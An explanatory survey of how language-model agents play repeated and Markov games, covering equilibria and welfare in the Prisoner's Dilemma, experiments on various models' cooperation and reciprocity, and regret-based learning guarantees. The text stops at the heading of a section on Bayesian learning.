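# LLM agents in repeated and Markov games: convergence, cooperation and welfare

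## Repeated games, Markov games and how language models play them

A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, each seeing what the others did before. In a Markov game, which is more general, the players' moves also change the situation they face next. Economists and computer scientists have long used both to study when self-interested parties cooperate. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now play these games too, partly because companies are giving the models work whose results depend on what others do. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes agents that search for, compare and buy products for consumers. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, cite a case in which many LLM crawlers downloading training data from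 small code-hosting websites together generated so much traffic that some of the sites went down. Researchers study where the play of such agents settles, and how much the players and everyone else gain or lose when it does.

### Stage games, repeated games and Markov games

The stage game is a single round in which each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices. The combination of choices, called the joint action, determines everyone's payoff. A repeated game consists of multiple rounds of the stage game. A strategy for it must specify how a player acts after any possible sequence of past rounds, so Kang defines it as a function from the list of earlier joint actions to a probability for each action the player could take next.

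A Markov game adds a state. Picture two fishing crews on one lake: the state is the number of fish left, the joint action is the pair of catches, and today's catches determine both today's income and tomorrow's stock. The definition that Piche and colleagues use has five parts:

- a set of states;
- the actions open to each player in each state;
- a reward function for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and joint action;
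- a probability distribution over starting states.

A game is Markov if its transition rule depends on nothing earlier than the current state. Each player tries to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward in round t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a point ten rounds away is worth about 0.35 now. A player's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into a probability for each action.

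A repeated game is a Markov game whose state is the history of joint actions. Each round adds the latest joint action to that history, which gives the next state. If each player ignores the history and keeps the same strategy in every round, the players cannot reward or punish one another, so the only equilibria they can produce are repetitions of stage-game equilibria.

A repeated game with two players and two actions each has four joint actions per round and more than a million possible histories after ten rounds, so many experiments show the players only the last few rounds. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that if all players condition only on the last L rounds, the equilibria of the repeated game match those of a finite Markov game whose states are the possible L-round histories. In the two-player, two-action example, L = 3 gives 64 states,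 plus those for the shorter histories in the opening rounds.

### Equilibrium and welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. These are the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave to LLMs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
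|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives up one point and gives the other player two. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes some player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both players do better under mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are Pareto efficient, including the two in which one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so an efficient outcome can be unfair. Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs,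 which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. It excludes effects on anyone outside the game. For example, two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating in the game's sense, but social welfare does not count the loss to customers who pay those prices.

### When cooperation is stable

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another follows. It makes little mathematical difference whether δ is a chance of continuing or a discount on later payoffs. Both players follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who sticks to the rule expects

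2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Sticking to the rule is at least as good as betrayal when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Betrayal gains one point today and loses one point in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ = 1/2. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and a greater temptation to defect would raise it.

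The threat behind grim trigger is also credible. Once someone has defected, both players intend to defect for ever, and defecting is the best response to a player who always defects. A set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points those strategies would never lead to, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Two players using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, are in Nash equilibrium here when δ is at least 1/2. But if one of them defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. The player whose turn it is to punish can expect 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, whereas forgiving would bring 2 every round. Forgiving is better for any δ above 1/2, so the tit-for-tat equilibrium is not subgame-perfect in that range.

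All this depends on the end being uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because nothing they do can affect the future. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. By this backward induction, constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. People do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. A slight doubt about whether the other player will reason all the way back can be enough to make cooperation sensible. Still, announcing the number of rounds sets a different problem from announcing a probability that play continues. Tewolde and colleagues describe a continuation probability to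 the models, but run a fixed 15 rounds and weight each round's payoff by the probability that play would have reached it. This avoids the noise of ending games at random and keeps the scoring consistent with the game described in the prompt.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, but so can many other outcomes. The folk theorem holds that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided the game can produce it and each player gets more than it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that floor is one point a round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between none and all, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds. Social welfare in equilibrium can therefore lie anywhere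 from 2 to 4 points a round. Agents reported to have "reached a Nash equilibrium" of a repeated game may have done as well as possible, as badly as two players who never cooperate, or anything in between.

### What it means for play to settle

"Convergence" can refer to play or to training. Two models may settle into a steady pattern of moves after a few rounds of one conversation, without any training. A model's policy may also stop changing over many updates of its weights. Neither kind of convergence implies the other. For example, training could converge on tit-for-tat, but if one of the resulting players then defected once by mistake, both would alternate between cooperation and defection and never settle.

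Play can also settle on different things. Kang separates convergence to an equilibrium of the stage game from convergence to an equilibrium of the repeated game. An agent that predicts the other's next move and picks the best reply to it, round by round, can reach the first kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means defection, because defection is the best reply to every prediction. To sustain cooperation out of self-interest, an agent has to estimate how the other player will react later, and compare whole courses of play. (Other results use neither test and look at regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what its best single action would have earned.)

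A record of moves is weak evidence about which equilibrium, if any, the players are in. Fifty rounds of mutual cooperation could come from two grim-trigger players, who are in equilibrium when δ is high enough. They could also come from two models that cooperate unconditionally, which are not in equilibrium because either could gain by defecting. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to make one side defect and watch how the other responds.

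### A language model as a player

An LLM takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. To turn it into a player, a short program writes a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the goal and the moves so far, then calls the model. The program searches the reply for an action, gets the other player's action the same way, works out the payoffs, adds the result to the history and starts the next round. The policy is the model together with its prompt, so changing either one can change how it plays.

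Several details of this loop affect how results should be read. Listing payoffs in a prompt does not give the model a goal, so Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points. A model has no memory between calls beyond what the program puts into the prompt, which in their main experiments is the last three rounds. Training data contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so experimenters disguise it. Piche and colleagues leave out the game's name and call the actions A and B, and Tewolde and colleagues use short anonymous tags. LLMs are also poor at acting randomly on purpose, so Tewolde and colleagues have the model give a probability for each action, and their program draws the move. Finally, the experimenter needs a rule for replies that contain no legal action.

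The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt, do not change during play. It can adapt to an opponent only through in-context learning, using the game history that accumulates in its prompt, and it loses that adaptation when the history is removed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting changes in behavior carry over to the next game.

### How fine-tuning changes a player

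Reinforcement learning has a model play and makes the actions that turned out well more probable, whereas some other fine-tuning has it imitate examples of good play. Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the simplest, do this directly by raising or lowering the log-probability of each action taken, in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the action did than the agent's expected result. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma where both players cooperate half the time, cooperating yields 1 point on average and defecting 2, so the agent expects 1.5. Defection therefore has an advantage of +0.5 and cooperation −0.5, and the update shifts probability towards defection. The same happens whatever the opponent's rate of cooperation, as long as the opponent does not react.

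The training program has to estimate the expected result because nobody knows it exactly. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In a game of many rounds, the prompts soon differ because each contains its own game's history, and sampling a new group at every turn would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games from the same random seed and compare each game, round by round, with the average of the others. If three games return 4, 6 and 8 points from the first round on, their advantages in that round are −3, 0 and +3.

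Papers on this subject use "baseline" in two senses, sometimes within a few pages. The average that GRPO subtracts is an advantage baseline. It makes the updates less noisy, and it does not change their average direction because it does not depend on the action being evaluated. A comparison baseline is the simpler method or agent that a new method has to beat, such as the unmodified social dilemmas against which Tewolde and colleagues measure their cooperation mechanisms.

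Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train a pair of thin matrices for each large one, adding the pair's product to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Piche and colleagues also use adapters because they are small enough to store many of them, which lets the current agent train against many earlier versions of itself.

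Training programs often regularise the payoff with an entropy bonus, a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty or both. The entropy bonus rewards randomness, which keeps a policy from fixing on one action before it has tried the others. The KL penalty lowers the payoff when the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before training, and so helps to keep the model's language intact. For a policy π and a reference π₀, the divergence is the sum over actions of π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]. If the reference cooperates 90% of the time and training reduces that to 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the shift incurs a penalty of 0.18 points but gains 0.8 in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so the penalty would not prevent it. Regularisation also changes where training can converge. Players who must stay somewhat random may settle on a quantal response equilibrium, in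 which better actions are more likely but never certain, instead of a Nash equilibrium.

These methods were developed for single agents in a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a game fits that description only while the other players' policies stay fixed, so it no longer fits once they learn too. In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, every update also changes the opponent, so actions that earned a high advantage in one batch of games may earn a low one in the next. Good results in self-play can also reflect habits that only the copies share, so researchers add cross-play, in which the model plays against different models or agents from separate training runs.

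## Untrained models in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes

Most experiments on language models in repeated games use released models without fine-tuning them on the games, and vary only the prompt and the opponent. Early studies disagreed about whether these models are unforgiving or too kind. Newer studies suggest that the answer depends on the model and often on a single sentence of the prompt.

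### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, then a few months old, play ten-round games with two actions per player. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* adds Claude 2 and Llama 2, both from 2023, and human opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. The prompt states the number of rounds.

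GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a scripted player that always cooperated. Against a script that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, which is the grim trigger strategy. It scored 90 points and the script 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating at once, the scores would have been 72 and 82, so its continued defection gained it 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium of a game with a known end, but GPT-4 did not play that equilibrium, since it cooperated with the unconditional cooperator even in the last round. When Akata and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating with the script that defected once, starting in the third round.

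Battle of the Sexes tests coordination. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Going to football together gives them 10 and 7 points, going to ballet together gives them 7 and 10, and going separately gives them nothing. People who play this repeatedly often take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5 points a round. But GPT-4 chose its favourite every time when it played against a script that alternated, so the two met in only half the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points instead of 85.

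GPT-4 could see the pattern, however. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the script's next move, its predictions were right from round 5, and from round 3 if the prompt described it as an outside observer. They therefore tried a "social chain-of-thought" prompt, which asks for a prediction of the other player's move first and for a choice based on that prediction second. GPT-4 then began to alternate in round 5, and the share of coordinated rounds rose from 50% to 80%. (Kang's convergence results build on the same idea of predicting before acting.)

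The prompt also helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played with the prompted GPT-4 earned about 0.7 points more per round in Battle of the Sexes than those who played with the ordinary version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not measurably change participants' scores.

Some other models of the period appeared more cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the newer Llama 3 in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and rarely retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was closer to human players and mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. Because the opponent's moves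 did not depend on the model's, the best reply was to defect in every round. By that standard Llama 3 played best, and the other two gave up points even though the prompt told them to collect as many as possible.

### Strategies of five models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, rather than relying on records of play. They labelled the actions L and R and told the models that the game lasts "several rounds". Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. They then gave the model the previous round's outcome and asked for a single letter, repeating each question 50 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which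 date from 2025, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which date from 2024. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
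| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

All five models kept up mutual cooperation, and all but Llama always punished a lone defection. They differed mainly in whether and how they returned to cooperation afterwards. GPT-4o never did, which is again the grim trigger strategy. Claude's answers match Forgiver, the strategy of defecting once in response to a defection and then offering cooperation again.

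Forgiver is only just an equilibrium strategy. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points while Forgiver cooperates, 1 while Forgiver punishes, then 5 again, for an average of 3. Mutual cooperation also gives each player 3, so the defector gains nothing in an endless game without discounting. If there is any chance that the game will stop, the defector does better, because each 5 arrives before the 1 that follows. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were Nash equilibria in the endless game, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria with a 1% chance of stopping after each round. Claude's strategy still came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments they computed between the models' strategies, probably because none of its opponents always defected.

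They then raised the stated chance of stopping from 1% to 50%. Gemini went from nearly always cooperating in the first round to doing so less than half the time, while Claude's answers did not change. In another series, they set mutual cooperation at 10 points, mutual defection at x, and lone defection at 10 + x. A constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than mutual cooperation earns once x is above 5. Claude still played Forgiver at x = 9, where such an opponent would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 100% at x = 0 to 10% at x = 9.

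Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another, with one game for each pairing. When they told the models that the game would last "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games and the other models never defected. In a test with a single round, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected all 50 times, Gemini 42 times and Llama never. A known last round presents the same choice as a single-round game, but Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round and defected in the single-round game. This suggests that they were responding to the description of the game as repeated and not to the number of rounds left.

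### Telling reciprocity from habit

To test whether a model reciprocates or just cooperates out of habit, researchers can make the other player defect. They can also remove the reason to cooperate and see whether the model still does.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran the first test on 25 models, pooling ten kinds of cooperation game. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, cooperated in 83.6% and 0.3%, so both models clearly reciprocate. GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025, cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so it almost always defected, whatever its opponent did. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the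 opponent's strategy mid-game and found that the models adapted within a few rounds.

The last of ten rounds is a version of the second test. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. The single-round result for Claude Sonnet 4 favours the second explanation, at least for that older model, because a player that valued cooperation for its own sake would have cooperated in a single round too.

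These figures are not fully comparable across models. Most of the large models in the study, including Opus 4.6, played each scripted opponent only once per game and never played another model, whereas the smaller ones also played one another. The 48-fold gap that Affonso reports between the overall cooperation rates of GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) therefore partly reflects different opponents. Results for the same model can also conflict between studies. Llama 3.3 70B always continued mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test, but in Affonso's study it cooperated in only 14% of rounds after the other player cooperated, and in 22% after a defection. The two studies used different prompts, sampling settings and sets of games, and nobody has shown which of these caused the conflict.

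Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, applied the second test more fully in a group game with a state. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − p), which is more than 20 when p is below 1/2. The group should therefore pay exactly 120 when p is above 1/2 and nothing when p is below 1/2, and at p = 0 any payment is wasted.

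The table gives the average total payment per player when all six players were copies of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B are from 2025, and the other three models are from 2026. In the last three columns, the players were also told in the prompt that only their own final cash matters.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
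|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the prompt didn't state a goal, four of the five models paid about as much to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen as one that could. The original prompt pushes them towards paying by saying that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording made little difference. Stating the goal nearly stopped Claude and Gemini from paying when there was no risk. Even then, both paid their full share at a risk of 10%, where each member of a group that paid nothing would keep 36 units on average. Extreme caution could explain this. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at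 high risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly say which choice would earn more at each level of risk, but their payments barely reflected their answers.

The title of Huynh and colleagues' study slightly overstates the result, because most of the models did adapt to the other players. Each model played with five scripted partners. The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, and risk explained almost none. Once the outcome was settled, Claude and Gemini nearly stopped paying, but Qwen and Grok paid another 8 to 16 units, which no belief about their partners could justify. Some of this extra payment may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the running total.

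Meeting the target was a poor indicator of welfare. Groups of Grok players always met it but lost 80% of their possible payoff because they kept paying long after the pool was full. Groups of Gemini players also always met it, but they paid exactly the required amount, which left no margin. When a Qwen player replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to pay nothing in the final round.

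### Framing, personas, language and payoff size

Adding a sentence about goals to the prompt can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model does. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral prompt. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated in most or all first rounds under the neutral prompt, but in none when "Maximize your own number of points" was added, although that prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. GPT-5 and Llama still always cooperated in the first round. When told "Try to get more points than the other agent", every model except Llama almost always defected. When told "Be a saint", every model except Llama always cooperated, even just after the other player had exploited it. Tewolde and colleagues tell their models to maximise their own points, so the cooperation rates they report are not directly comparable with those from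 a neutral prompt.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that in tournaments between teams, Qwen3 and Phi-4, two open models from 2025, cooperated more when repeated play was combined with rivalry between teams than with either alone. But the goal stated in the prompt also changed, from the highest personal score to the highest group score or both, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the changed goal from the effect of rivalry.

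Personas have a similar effect. Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 fifteen roles, such as a community organiser or a ruthless equities trader, and had each play against four scripted strategies. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 cooperated most in altruistic roles, followed by cooperative, neutral, selfish and competitive ones. In the altruistic and cooperative roles, it also responded to the opponent's moves.

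The models' sensitivity to language and payoff size is more troubling, because translating the rules or multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the equilibria unchanged. Pal and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large in which the strategies the models appeared to follow depended strongly on both the size of the payoffs and whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues cite a finding that LLMs cooperate more as the stakes rise, the opposite of what evolutionary models predict. Changing x in Pal and colleagues' own games, by contrast, gave the models a reason to change their play, because it altered how much a defector gained relative to a cooperator.

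### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025) found that in six economic games, these models cooperated less than ordinary models and were less willing to punish players who did not cooperate. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games, where each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone but does best by paying nothing.

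Free-riding is the right answer in a single round, so a model that defects there may just have understood the game. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, defected in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' single-round trials, and the models in Tewolde and colleagues' study also defected in single-round dilemmas.

The objection is weaker when the other player can respond. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, while one that always cooperates earns 30. GPT-5 Nano, a reasoning model, defects almost constantly, a mistake that would lose it many points against tit-for-tat.

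It is less clear that reasoning causes the mistake. The full GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues ran at high reasoning effort, cooperated in the first nine of ten rounds and defected in the last, where defecting does increase a player's payoff. Reasoning models also differ from non-reasoning models in their training and often in size, so the cleanest comparison is one model with its reasoning switched on and off. Affonso reports this comparison for two models. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

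## Two guarantees of convergence from low regret and Bayesian learning

The experiments so far show what particular models did with particular prompts. Theory can also establish where play must settle if the players learn in a certain way, and two such guarantees are relevant to language models. The first requires only that every player ends up with low regret, while the second, based on Bayesian learning, requires every player to learn its opponent's strategy and respond well to it. They lead to different kinds of equilibrium, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma only the second allows lasting cooperation.

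### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Regret compares what a player earned with what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. If aₜ is its action in round t, bₜ the other players' actions and u its payoff, its external regret is

R(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where both sums run over the T rounds. (Some training methods track the regret of a whole team instead.) A learning rule is "no-regret" if R(T)/T shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do. Total regret can still rise, as long as it rises more slowly than the number of rounds, or sublinearly.

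The obvious rule, choosing the action with the lowest total loss so far, does not guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose action 1 loses 5 points in the first round and action 2 loses nothing. From then on the two take turns losing 10 points, starting with action 2. The action with the lowest total is then always the one about to lose. The rule loses 10 points a round, while sticking to either action would lose about 5, so regret grows by about 5 points a round. Two rules avoid this by randomising, and both keep regret sublinear against any sequence of losses. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds noise to the totals before comparing them, and follow-the-regularised-leader picks actions at random, giving better ones a higher probability.

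If every player has no regret, the frequencies of the joint actions over the whole game approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. This is weaker than Nash equilibrium, because it also allows many patterns in which the players' actions are correlated. In Battle of the Sexes, players who take turns average 8.5 points a round. A player who always went to their favourite event while the other alternated would average 5, so turn-taking has a regret of −3.5 a round. Turn-taking is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, because two players choosing independently cannot split their evenings equally between the two events and always meet.

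The guarantee covers only averages. The moves themselves may keep cycling for ever.

### Where pre-trained models have low regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models of the time. Before each round, the prompt listed the loss each action would have incurred in every earlier round, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The prompt told the model to use this history but did not mention regret.

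The basic tests used two actions with losses between 0 and 10, which varied at random, followed a steady trend or moved in waves. Regret grew sublinearly in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than the two standard algorithms. Results were weaker in longer runs of 500 rounds, with only the running totals in the prompt. GPT-4o's regret on random losses grew roughly as T^0.85, compared with about T^0.6 for follow-the-regularised-leader. At these rates, doubling the number of rounds cuts regret per round by about 10% for GPT-4o and 24% for follow-the-regularised-leader.

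Park and colleagues then had models play one another in six standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models' regret was sublinear in every type of game and often lower than that of the standard algorithms.

Park and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain GPT-4's behaviour. People tend to choose better options more often, but with some noise, a pattern called quantal response. Park and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict the best action from noisy information would, under idealised assumptions, behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader. A quantal response model fitted to GPT-4's choices predicted its regret well on the sequences where GPT-4 performed well, but predicted it poorly where GPT-4 failed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data fits the assumptions.

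### Where they fail, and training on regret

GPT-4 did well on the alternating losses that defeat the best-record rule, because it recognised the pattern. Park and colleagues therefore made the pattern harder to recognise. In each round, one action lost between 9 and 10 points and the other lost an amount that shrank over time, with the actions swapping roles every round. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo showed sublinear regret on this sequence.

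The models also failed against an adversary that saw the model's probabilities each round, then gave a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. The two losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average. A model that puts 80% on one action every round loses 8 on average, so its regret is at least 3 a round. A model can keep its regret low only by staying close to 50–50.

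To remedy this, Park and colleagues propose a training objective called regret loss. Ordinary training on decisions needs examples labelled with the right action, but regret can be computed without labels. The training program samples many sequences of losses, runs the model on each, calculates its regret and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. It emphasises the sequences with the highest regret, so with enough samples it comes close to minimising the worst-case regret. For a simple network with one attention layer, they prove that, under certain conditions, the best solution is follow-the-regularised-leader.

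The networks trained this way were small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, not GPT-4 or its competitors. They kept regret low on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed to do so. In repeated games, though, GPT-4 had lower regret than they did, even without this training.

### Swap regret

External regret can be zero even when a player makes obvious mistakes. Suppose a player of rock–paper–scissors repeats a cycle of three rounds, in which its rock meets paper, its paper meets rock and its scissors meet scissors. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the player averages zero. Any fixed action would have done the same, so its external regret is zero. But it could have won every round by playing scissors whenever it played rock, and rock whenever it played scissors. Swap regret measures such gains by comparing the player's total with what the best rule of the form "replace each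 action i with action σ(i)" would have earned. In this example, swap regret is one point a round.

If every player has no swap regret, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium can be described using a mediator who draws a joint action and privately tells each player its part. No player gains by disobeying, even after hearing its instruction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player might gain by disobeying after hearing its instruction, but not by ignoring the mediator from the start.

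*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends regret loss to swap regret. Its network copies the structure of a classical algorithm by Blum and Mansour, which keeps a separate no-regret learner for each action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the learner for rock outputs probabilities for what to play in place of rock. The learners' outputs form a table of switching probabilities, and the player chooses a mix of actions that this table leaves unchanged. The algorithm then gives each learner the loss multiplied by the probability of that learner's action.

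In a weighted version of rock–paper–scissors, the trained network performed nearly as well as the classical algorithm. After 20 rounds, the most a player could have gained by replacing one action with another was 0.063 points a round, compared with 0.062 for the classical algorithm and 0.111 for choosing uniformly at random. Park and Ozdaglar had to rescale the learned weights by the number of actions to get this result, and without rescaling the figure was 0.097. They prove that the classical algorithm's settings are a stationary point of training, where the gradient is zero, but not that training will reach it. They leave the application to real LLMs for later work.

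In games with two actions per player, swap regret is at most twice the external regret, or zero if external regret is negative, so it adds little. Training on swap regret would therefore not change where play settles in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Low regret rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *CoopEval*, defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating, so a player's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. If both players always cooperate, each player's regret stays at 1 per round, and social welfare is at its maximum of 4. If both always defect, they have zero regret and social welfare is 2. Mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so the guarantee means that low-regret players converge to the lowest social welfare possible in the game.

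This is because the formula holds the opponent's moves fixed. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a player has 20 points, and the formula compares this with the 30 it would have earned by defecting against ten cooperative moves. But an opponent playing grim trigger would have defected in every round after the player's first defection. Constant defection would then have earned 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 12 in total. The player therefore has a regret of 10, even though cooperating earned it 8 points more than constant defection would have.

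Sublinear regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that the share of cooperative moves falls towards zero. But in Akata and colleagues' version, GPT-4 cooperated with its copy for all ten rounds, at a regret of 2 points a round. One likely reason GPT-4 had lower regret in Park and colleagues' experiments is that they never showed it the payoff table. It saw only what each of its own actions would have earned in past rounds, which gave it no reason to expect the other player to reciprocate cooperation.

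Low regret is a sensible goal when the environment does not react, or when the opponents are trying to do harm. It is also compatible with high welfare, as turn-taking in Battle of the Sexes shows. But it is the wrong training objective in a social dilemma among players who reciprocate.

### The Bayesian route to Nash equilibrium

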